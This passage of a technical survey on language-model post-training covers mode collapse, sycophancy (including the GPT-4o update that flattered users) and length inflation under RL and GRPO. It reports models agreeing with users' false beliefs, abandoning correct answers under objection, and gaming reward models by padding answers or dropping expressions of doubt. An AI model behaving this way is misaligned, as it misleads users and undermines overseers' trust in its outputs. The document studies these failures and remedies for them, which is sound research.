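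### When one answer is simply better

Matching the population is a poor aim for questions with a right answer. If 70% of annotators recognize the correct answer, a policy that matches them perfectly is wrong 30% of the time, while the "collapsed" policy with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equal probability is wrong 0.02% of the time. Xiao and colleagues accept this and call for matching only where the answer depends on opinion or preference.

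The two cases are hard to separate in practice because the comparisons look the same whether the 30% hold a different opinion or made a mistake. Slocum and colleagues used a data set in which annotators disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that disagreement was probably due to chance. Their models performed best at a setting between standard training and proportional representation, perhaps because favouring the majority filters out some of this noise.

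Even when people really disagree, a model that answers at random in the right proportions may not help anyone. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain that wants to know how many customers would prefer a vegan dish. A model could state the percentage, which would be more useful than recommending the dish to a random share of the people who ask. A vegan who asks for a recipe needs a vegan one, however many other people eat meat.

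Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether models can still adapt in this way after one-sided training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday decisions that pit opposing cultural values against each other, such as individualism and collectivism. The models soon chose the trained side by default, as the data taught them to, but they also became worse at following explicit instructions to take the other side. For the same number of training steps, a weaker KL penalty caused a greater loss of this ability, so the loss depends on the training procedure as well as the data.

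In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view; only a small share were refusals. Training the model on this identification task alone restored much of the lost ability and left its default answers mostly unchanged. An assistant can therefore favour one view by default and still express others on request.

For the default answers, Dierking and colleagues propose that developers choose how often each perspective should appear, then maximize the reward while staying close to those shares. This avoids the problem of multiple wordings, because the target applies to perspectives rather than individual texts. It also makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to decide which views deserve a share and how large each share should be. Another language model also has to judge which view each response expresses.

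### Two explanations for repetitive answers

Fine-tuned models also lose variety in text that expresses no opinion. Researchers usually call this mode collapse. In an example from Slocum and colleagues, a model trained with direct preference optimization often gave the doctor in its stories the same name.

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual settings of the objective cause mode collapse. They analyze the policy that perfect training would produce. With a common setting of $\beta = 0.001$, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by $e^{100}$, more than $10^{43}$, so even a trivial difference in score almost eliminates the second-best answer. Answers with equal rewards keep their reference odds at any $\beta$, so a rare correct solution stays rare compared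 with a common one. Small simulations confirmed both predictions.

GX-Chen and colleagues adjust the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold to cancel the reference model's preferences among them. Suppose two correct answers each earn a reward of 1, and the reference model gives one four times as often as the other. With $\beta = 0.1$, the method adds $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$ to the rarer answer's reward. This multiplies its odds relative to the other answer by four, so the optimal policy gives both equally often. The researchers report that the method improved both quality and variety in language models and in models that generate molecules.

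Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look for the cause in the human judgements. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar and easily processed material, so annotators may prefer typical text even when it is no better. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer data set that annotators had rated equally correct. The response that a pretrained model considered more likely tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness. They model the reward as

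$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x),$$

ignoring noise, and estimate $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one pretrained model and 0.65 with another. An $\alpha$ of zero would mean no taste for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy raises the reference model's probabilities to a power:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

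If the reference model tells one joke 60% of the time and an equally good joke 40% of the time, the split stays at 60/40 without typicality bias. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, the exponent is 1.5 and the first joke's share rises to 65%. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 raises the exponent to 6 and the share to 92%.

The two explanations fit together, since the annotators' preference for typical text turns ties into small reward gaps and a small $\beta$ enlarges them. Typicality bias is a data bias that the training procedure amplifies. Its size is uncertain because the estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, so the estimates can't simply be inserted into the formula. Equally correct responses may also differ in clarity, and clear writing may be more predictable, so the estimates may partly reflect a preference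 for clarity.

Zhang and colleagues restore variety without changing the model, using a prompt that asks for several responses and a probability for each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as asking for one response at a time, and recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Much of that variety therefore survives fine-tuning.

This doesn't show that typicality bias caused the loss, because asking for several answers at once should increase variety whatever the cause. The stated probabilities may not matter much. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for all the answers, using simple questions. With up to 100 answers, adding probabilities raised Llama 8B's coverage slightly, from 92.4% to 93.8%, but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%.

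### What the KL penalty does to variety

Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the loss of variety, but Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that it preserved variety, though it sometimes reduced accuracy. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* describes a small transformer they trained to find paths through a network of 100 points. Without the penalty, the variety of its paths kept shrinking even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training problems.

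An identity given in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) explains most of the disagreement. Multiplied by $\beta$, it reads

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta H(\pi) + \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),$$

where $H$ is the entropy. The KL penalty thus combines a bonus for variety with a pull towards responses that the reference model considers likely. Compared with having no penalty, it preserves variety. Compared with the preferences in the reward model, the bonus is too small whenever $\beta$ is below 1, and the pull adds the reference model's skew. Raising $\beta$ strengthens both parts, which is why A's share in the 20/80 example falls from 99.92% to 37% and then to 21%, passing 70% on the way.

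The same source offers a proof that the penalty "prevents mode collapse", but the proof shows only that every answer keeps a probability above zero, a condition met even by an answer that appears 0.02% of the time.

Slocum and colleagues propose giving the two parts separate weights. If the entropy bonus has weight 1 and the pull has weight 0.1, the optimal policy in the 20/80 example gives A 67% of the time, close to the population's 70%. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, a larger entropy bonus made responses more varied. It reduced quality less than the usual method of raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the probabilities of each token separately, but quality still declined when the bonus was large.

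The direction in which training measures the divergence may also matter. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with verifiable rewards on mathematics and database queries. Training with the usual penalty, or with none, improved the first attempt but reduced the chance that at least one of many attempts would succeed. These models could solve only about 85% of the problems they could solve before training. No annotators were involved, so typicality bias can't be the only cause of lost variety.

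The usual penalty is an average over the policy's own responses. Once the policy stops producing a solution, that solution no longer appears in the samples, and the penalty can't restore it. Li and colleagues reversed the penalty's direction by averaging over the original model's responses, which still include the lost solutions, and report better results for both single and repeated attempts. Their method also removes the penalty on difficult problems, so the gain doesn't come only from the change of direction. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than the strength of the penalty and the size of the rewards, but their argument assumes perfect optimization, where a solution can't disappear for lack of samples.

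### How equally good answers disappear

With verifiable rewards, all correct answers usually earn the same reward, so the optimal policy keeps their relative odds. Training can still eliminate some of them. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a policy with 300 possible responses, including two groups of correct ones. At each step, the policy sampled 8, 16 or 32 responses and learned from them. Even when the two groups began with equal probability, chance differences between the samples accumulated until one group dominated. With unlimited samples, the groups would have stayed equal.

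In 92.4% of 900 runs with equal and unequal groups, one group shrank until it would supply less than one response per sample on average. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates, although every run included a small KL penalty. The loss of variety is systematic, even though which group disappears is random when the groups start out equal.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that collapse occurs even without sampling errors. As in Huang and colleagues' example, an answer's score changes in proportion to its probability. Suppose a policy gives one correct answer 50% of the time, another 30%, and a wrong answer 20%. Both correct answers beat the average reward of 0.8 by 0.2, but their scores rise at rates of 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common answer extends its lead. Sinha and colleagues call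 this collapse inevitable, but the optimum under a KL penalty keeps the odds between the two correct answers at 5 to 3, though a weak penalty may not be enough in practice.

One correction divides each reward by how often the same outcome appears in the sample. In a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, this spread the policy across all four, while the standard method concentrated it on one. The correction requires counting identical outcomes, which is easy on a grid but much harder for essays or proofs.

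Li, Galhotra and Cardie instead store varied correct solutions from the base model and train on them again when the policy becomes less likely to produce them. On six mathematics benchmarks, this raised a small Qwen model's average success within eight attempts from 45.4% to 46.9%, but left its success on single attempts almost unchanged. In the same comparison, the method from *The Choice of Divergence* scored 45.1%, slightly below ordinary training.

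### Which stage loses the variety

Models can lose most of their variety before reinforcement learning begins. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two lines of models, Think and Instruct, through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning. The Think line lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, and the Instruct line in direct preference optimization. The study suggests that the breadth of the supervised examples explains the difference. In the Think line, reinforcement learning then made responses more varied in content on most tasks, but more uniform in wording.

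Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's outputs less varied either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) compares the variety of a model's outputs with that of the data it should imitate, and finds that outputs can be too varied or too uniform, depending on the model and the data set. In either case, fine-tuning can bring their variety closer to that of the data.

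Comparisons of variety across training stages can have the same two weaknesses as the study of OLMo 3's stories about workers. Each stage changes both the data and the method, and the base model may get a different kind of prompt. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), for example, prompts the base version of OLMo 2 7B with plain text and the three later versions in a chat format.

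## Sycophancy: a tilt in human judgements that optimization enlarges

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This behaviour is known as sycophancy. Most measurements define sycophancy more narrowly, as agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief when that belief is false or unsound.

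OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company adds that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift.

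None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The automated test results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. OpenAI judges such user trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used, so the trial was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to get good ratings.

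OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports an experiment that added only the new signal, so the stated cause is the company's judgement rather than a measured result.

### What human comparisons reward

Researchers had suspected for some years that human feedback contributes to sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers also examined 15,000 human comparisons collected by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict from these differences which response the person had preferred. Matching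 the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

In a test with 266 misconceptions, the reward model for Claude 2 scored a sycophantic answer above a plain correction 95% of the time. That figure probably exaggerates the model's bias toward agreement, because the plain corrections gave no explanation, while each sycophantic answer was the one that another reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. When the corrections explained the error, the Claude 2 reward model usually scored them higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

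Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During its reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work that they liked. But when the researchers sampled up to 32 responses from a different model and kept the highest-scoring one, the chosen responses repeated users' mistakes and agreed with wrong answers less often. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

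### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition that separates the two outcomes. Let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the false belief in a prompt and 0 if it doesn't. Because the optimal RLHF policy gives each of the base model's responses the weight $e^{r/\beta}$, its agreement rate is the base model's average of $A\,e^{r/\beta}$ divided by its average of $e^{r/\beta}$. Subtracting the base model's own agreement rate gives

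$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(A=1) - \Pr_{\mathrm{ref}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so optimization increases agreement with the false belief exactly when the covariance is positive. This happens if agreeing responses have a larger average weight than the others.

If the base model agrees with probability $p$, and the average weights are $m_1$ for agreeing responses and $m_0$ for the rest, the change becomes

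$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose the base model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and corrects it otherwise, agreement earns 0.2 more reward than correction, and $\beta = 0.1$. Agreeing answers then have a weight of $e^{0.2/0.1} = e^2 \approx 7.39$ relative to corrections, so the agreement rate rises to 0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7), or about 76%.

Optimization can only multiply the probability of agreeing answers, so a base model that never agrees ($p = 0$) will not change, whatever the reward. With the same reward and $\beta$, a base model that agrees 1% of the time would agree 7% of the time after optimization. However, this calculation treats each prompt separately. A real network shares its weights across prompts, so rewarding it for agreeing with true beliefs could also make it agree with false ones.

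When $\beta$ is large, optimization is weak and $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$. The change is then approximately $p(1-p)/\beta$ times the gap between the average reward for agreement and the average reward for correction, so its direction depends only on the sign of that gap. In the example, a $\beta$ of 10 would raise agreement by only 0.4 percentage points.

Strong optimization can lower the agreement rate even when agreement earns more on average, if a few corrections score very high. Suppose every agreeing answer earns 1, while 90% of corrections earn 0 and the other 10% earn 2. Agreement has the higher average reward, and weak optimization ($\beta = 10$) raises the agreement rate from 30% to about 32%. Under strong optimization ($\beta = 0.1$), the excellent corrections have such large weights that the rate falls to 0.02%. Similarly, a few very high-scoring sycophantic answers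 can raise the agreement rate under strong optimization even when corrections earn more on average.

Best-of-$N$ selection, the method that Sharma and colleagues used with up to 32 responses, follows a similar rule. The system draws $N$ responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. If $U$ is the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than a given response, the agreement rate changes by

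$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big(A,\; U^{N-1}\big).$$

If the base model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer outscores every correction, the system returns a correction only when all $N$ draws are corrections, which has probability $0.7^N$. Agreement therefore rises to 76% with four draws and 99.7% with sixteen. Only the ranking matters, so a reward gap of 0.002 would have the same effect as one of 0.2. As with PULSE's search, the effect arises during use, without any change to the model's weights.

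### From annotators to the reward gap

Shapira and colleagues trace the mean reward gap to comparisons between a response that agrees with the false belief and one that corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry model describes annotators' preferences correctly and the reward model fits them perfectly, the mean gap equals the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, averaged over these pairs. A gap of 0.2 means that annotators choose the agreeing response 55% of the time.

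In the example, the data bias is a 55/45 split among annotators, and how much training adds to it depends on $\beta$. With the same comparisons and base model, agreement rises from 30% to 34% if $\beta$ is 1, to 76% if it is 0.1, and to 96% if it is 0.05. If annotators were indifferent between the two answers, the rate would stay at 30% for any $\beta$. The annotators determine the direction of the change, while the base model and the optimization determine its size. Preference collapse comes from the same multiplication, but in that case the reward can represent a legitimate difference of opinion.

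The share of comparisons that agreement wins is not enough to predict the direction. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each win 60% of their comparisons, and the other 10% are so bad that they each win only 1%. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, because the few bad answers have strongly negative log-odds.

The reward model can also introduce a tilt of its own when preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the annotators' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316 but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.066. Swapping the labels gives the more worrying case, in which annotators favour correction but the reward favours agreement, and that part of the gap would be training bias.

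Annotators may favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that feedback produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, as with thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for agreement in three collections of human comparisons. A language model rated each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the other, how often it was less agreeable, and the difference between the two shares. The last column gives the same difference for invalid claims about moral or personal matters.

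| Collection | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Difference (points) | Difference for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference weak and note that it is often strongest where the user is right. But a weak preference can have a large effect after optimization. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of comparisons in the first two collections and 52% in the third, so the 55% in the example is not extreme. These figures cover both true and false claims, so they do not directly measure the tilt towards false beliefs.

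Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open platform. Its large difference for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own prompts, but the collections also differ in topics, instructions and annotators, any of which could explain the difference.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess or a challenge. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Three open reward models, with between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses. Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

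Some of the measured tilt may reflect style. The instructions to support the user could have produced warmer or more confident text, and the researchers did not control for sentiment or length. A few prompts also have no false belief to correct, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The researchers then applied best-of-$N$ selection to responses from another model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the average reward favoured agreement and fell on the others, as predicted. This test is limited because they used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to select the answers. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning with PPO than before. That comparison is closer to the theorem's subject but involves only one pair of models.

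### A penalty on agreement

The same formulas lead to a repair. Shapira and colleagues subtract a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward of any response that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops optimization from increasing agreement on a given prompt is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

In the example, the penalty is 0.1 × log 7.39 = 0.2, which equals the extra reward for agreement, so the agreement rate returns to 30%. The penalized optimum is the closest policy, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all policies that agree no more often than the base model. The penalty does not change the relative odds of any two corrections or of any two agreeing answers. If the reward already favours correction, the penalty is zero.

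The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the base model already had. It also requires a way to detect which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it, and a policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts that keeps average agreement constant. With this penalty, agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

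The researchers derived this remedy mathematically but did not train a model with it. They point to experiments in which Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Whether the minimal penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one remains untested.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Human comparisons cannot fully explain sycophancy if models are sycophantic before they train on any. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B at successive stages of training, using three tests. After supervised fine-tuning, every model's score was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training (direct preference optimization or a variant of it) raised the score in only four of the nine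 model-test pairs, by 4.2 points on average. The largest increase after supervised fine-tuning was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which followed preference training.

The 92% figure somewhat overstates how much of the sycophancy was in place before preference training, because a neutral model would still agree half the time on the opinion test. Tülu 3 scored 84.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 92.0% after preference training, so supervised fine-tuning had covered 83% of the distance from neutral to the final score. Human preferences may also have influenced the model indirectly during supervised fine-tuning, because larger models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the supervised data.

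A small increase after supervised fine-tuning does not show that the preference data are neutral either, because the factor $p(1-p)$ in the formula is small when a model already agrees nearly all the time. With the reward gap and $\beta$ from the earlier example, a model that agrees 92% of the time could rise only to 99%. On a test of giving up correct answers under pressure, scores after supervised fine-tuning were between 51% and 61%, which left more room for an increase. Preference training lowered two of these three scores, which suggests that it favoured standing firm for those models.

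In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues explain part of the disagreement between earlier studies by separating two behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. When a question included someone's claim about the answer, even models that had only been pretrained shifted towards the claim, and they shifted more for a professor than for an unreliable stranger. The team repeated ten such comparisons of sources and wordings across models and data sets. In 196 of 200 cases, the difference went in the same direction for the pretrained model and the finished model trained from it.

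The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. When a user said that a correct answer seemed wrong, without giving a reason or an alternative, the pretrained models mostly kept it. Every fine-tuned version gave up correct answers more often than its pretrained counterpart, including versions with only supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3, supervised fine-tuning produced the highest rate and preference training reduced it, while in OLMo 2 the rate rose at each stage.

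Yao and colleagues also show why counting changed answers can mislead. A user's claim that shifts the log-odds by 2 toward a wrong answer will change the model's answer if the correct one led by 1, but not if it led by 3. Fine-tuning made the typical lead two to twenty times as large, so a fine-tuned model can change its answers less often even though a claim shifts its log-odds just as much.

These results fit the theorem's account of amplification. The base model in the formula is the one that enters preference training, normally after supervised fine-tuning. A pretrained model that almost never gives way to an objection has a very small $p$ for the reward to multiply, but supervised fine-tuning can raise $p$ before preference training begins.

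### AI judges and user profiles

A reward can favour agreement without any human annotators. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each response with others to the same prompt. A language model supplied the rewards, using written criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The criteria for social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each of 20 values, one training run emphasized the value and another emphasized its opposite.

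After 1,000 steps, the models trained to emphasize the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained on the opposites. The gap grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at the end, and it was positive for all 20 values. Since the base model and the prompts were the same, the difference comes from the reward. However, the researchers had chosen these values because they were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 values chosen at random, some gaps were positive and others negative.

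They also tested 14 finished models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised the rate in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect. The profiles were synthetic and the messages were written to provoke sycophancy, so these rates do not measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use.

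## Longer answers after reinforcement learning: the reward model and the loss formula

Reinforcement learning often makes a language model's answers longer without making them correspondingly better. A reward model can cause this by scoring long answers too highly, much as it can score agreement too highly. The loss formula, which turns rewards into updates, can also cause it, even when a program checks the answers and gives no reward for length.

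### Reward models that favour length

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 on requests from Chatbot Arena, with scores from an open Skywork reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of open-ended requests, the 8-billion-parameter model's average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens, and the model's score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. A run with a modified reward scored 92.8 with an average of only 1,178 tokens, so the improvement did not require the extra length. On a second test, AlpacaEval, the 4-billion-parameter model's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

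Li and colleagues blame the reward model for this growth. Their experiment shows that the growth was avoidable, but it does not isolate the cause, because they did not repeat the run with a reward model that is neutral about length.

A reward model's preference for length may come from the human comparisons it is trained on or from the way it learns from them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as wordiness, lists or jargon, and compared which versions people and models that judge answers chose. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

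The reward models' training data also favoured some of these features. When only one of two responses contained a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Reward models could have learned to favour lists and jargon from these comparisons. The difference between +0.36 and −0.12 suggests that training then exaggerated such preferences. But part of that difference may be disagreement between two groups of people, because the annotators who labelled the training data did not judge the rewritten answers.

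### Corrections that overshoot or move the bias

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length by selecting their training data more carefully. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct answer of about 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

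An older reward model picked the correct answer much more often when that answer was padded. Several newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one. The five reward models included the one from the run by Li and colleagues, in which answers doubled in length. Mathematics problems may therefore be a poor guide to how a reward model treats length in open-ended requests, where a longer answer can also contain more information.

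The same study corrects for the bias within the reward model. It subtracts the average hidden state for concise correct answers from the average for padded correct ones, and treats the difference as the direction that represents length. Removing each hidden state's component along that direction reduced the bias in both the older and newer models without lowering their accuracy on the concise answers.

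A simpler remedy is to subtract a per-token penalty from the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Bias Substitution* with Llama 3.2 3B and the same Skywork reward model. They trained four models with each of three penalties (0, 4 and 8 points per 100 tokens).

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
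| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended, but the models became more confident and less accurate, though their accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the original model, so the penalty caused both changes. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, in which suppressing one bias shifts optimization pressure to a related one. A policy can shorten its answers by dropping phrases that express doubt, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

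The experiment gives stronger evidence for the side effects than for this explanation of them. Shorter answers also leave the model less space to work out a fact, which could lower accuracy without any shift towards confidence. Agreement with users, another bias that could have replaced length, did not change significantly.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction has worked, even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every answer. The same corrected reward model can improve one policy and harm another, depending on the reference model.

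They found a similar problem in practice with a published correction that estimates how reward changes with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, the correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled the answers to all prompts. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models favoured shorter answers on AlpacaEval and all five favoured longer ones on mathematics. A policy learns from comparisons within a prompt, so the pooled figure was misleading. They also surveyed 30 works on reducing reward bias, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved.

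Li and colleagues identify a different weakness in subtracted penalties. A policy can reduce the penalty by writing less, whether or not its answers are any good, and in their experiments such penalties lowered the task reward at every strength they tried. Their modified reward multiplies instead:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \times \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the original reward of response $i$, $\ell_i$ is its length and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average length of the responses sampled for that prompt. With their setting of $\alpha = 0.33$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.75 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length, so shortening it doesn't increase its reward. This reward produced the score of 92.8 with 1,178 tokens. However, Li and colleagues did not measure confidence, so their results don't rule out the kind of substitution that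 Lamparth and colleagues found.

### The two divisions in GRPO

All the training runs described so far in this section used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of $G$ responses, $o_1$ to $o_G$, which earn rewards $R_1$ to $R_G$. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}.$$

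The mean and the standard deviation cover only this group. PPO usually trains a second network to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average, which saves memory and computation. GRPO then adjusts the policy to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{\ell_i}\sum_{t}\frac{\pi(o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_{i,t})},$$

where the first sum runs over the responses and the second over the tokens of each one. As before, $\ell_i$ is the length of response $i$ in tokens. $\pi(o_{i,t})$ is the probability of its token number $t$ given the text before it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the responses. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the response, and a negative one lowers it. The full formula also includes clipping, which limits how far one update may profit from changing a token's probability, and often a KL penalty.

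Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, criticize two divisions in these formulas, one by response length and one by the standard deviation of the rewards. Both can bias training even if the rewards are perfectly accurate.

Suppose two wrong answers to the same question each have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a weight of −0.01 and each token of the long one a weight of −0.001. Training therefore penalizes each token of the long answer only a tenth as much, which pushes the policy towards longer wrong answers. The effect reverses for correct answers. Each token of a correct 100-token answer is reinforced ten times as strongly as each token of a correct 1,000-token answer, so the policy learns to give shorter correct answers.

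The division by length does not follow from the goal of maximizing the expected reward. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the standard policy gradient applies the response's whole advantage to each token. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, attribute growing answers more to giving every token the same advantage, in combination with the division by length. But the standard gradient requires equal credit when only the final answer earns a reward. Equal credit makes learning noisier, because it also credits tokens that did not help, but it doesn't by itself favour long answers.

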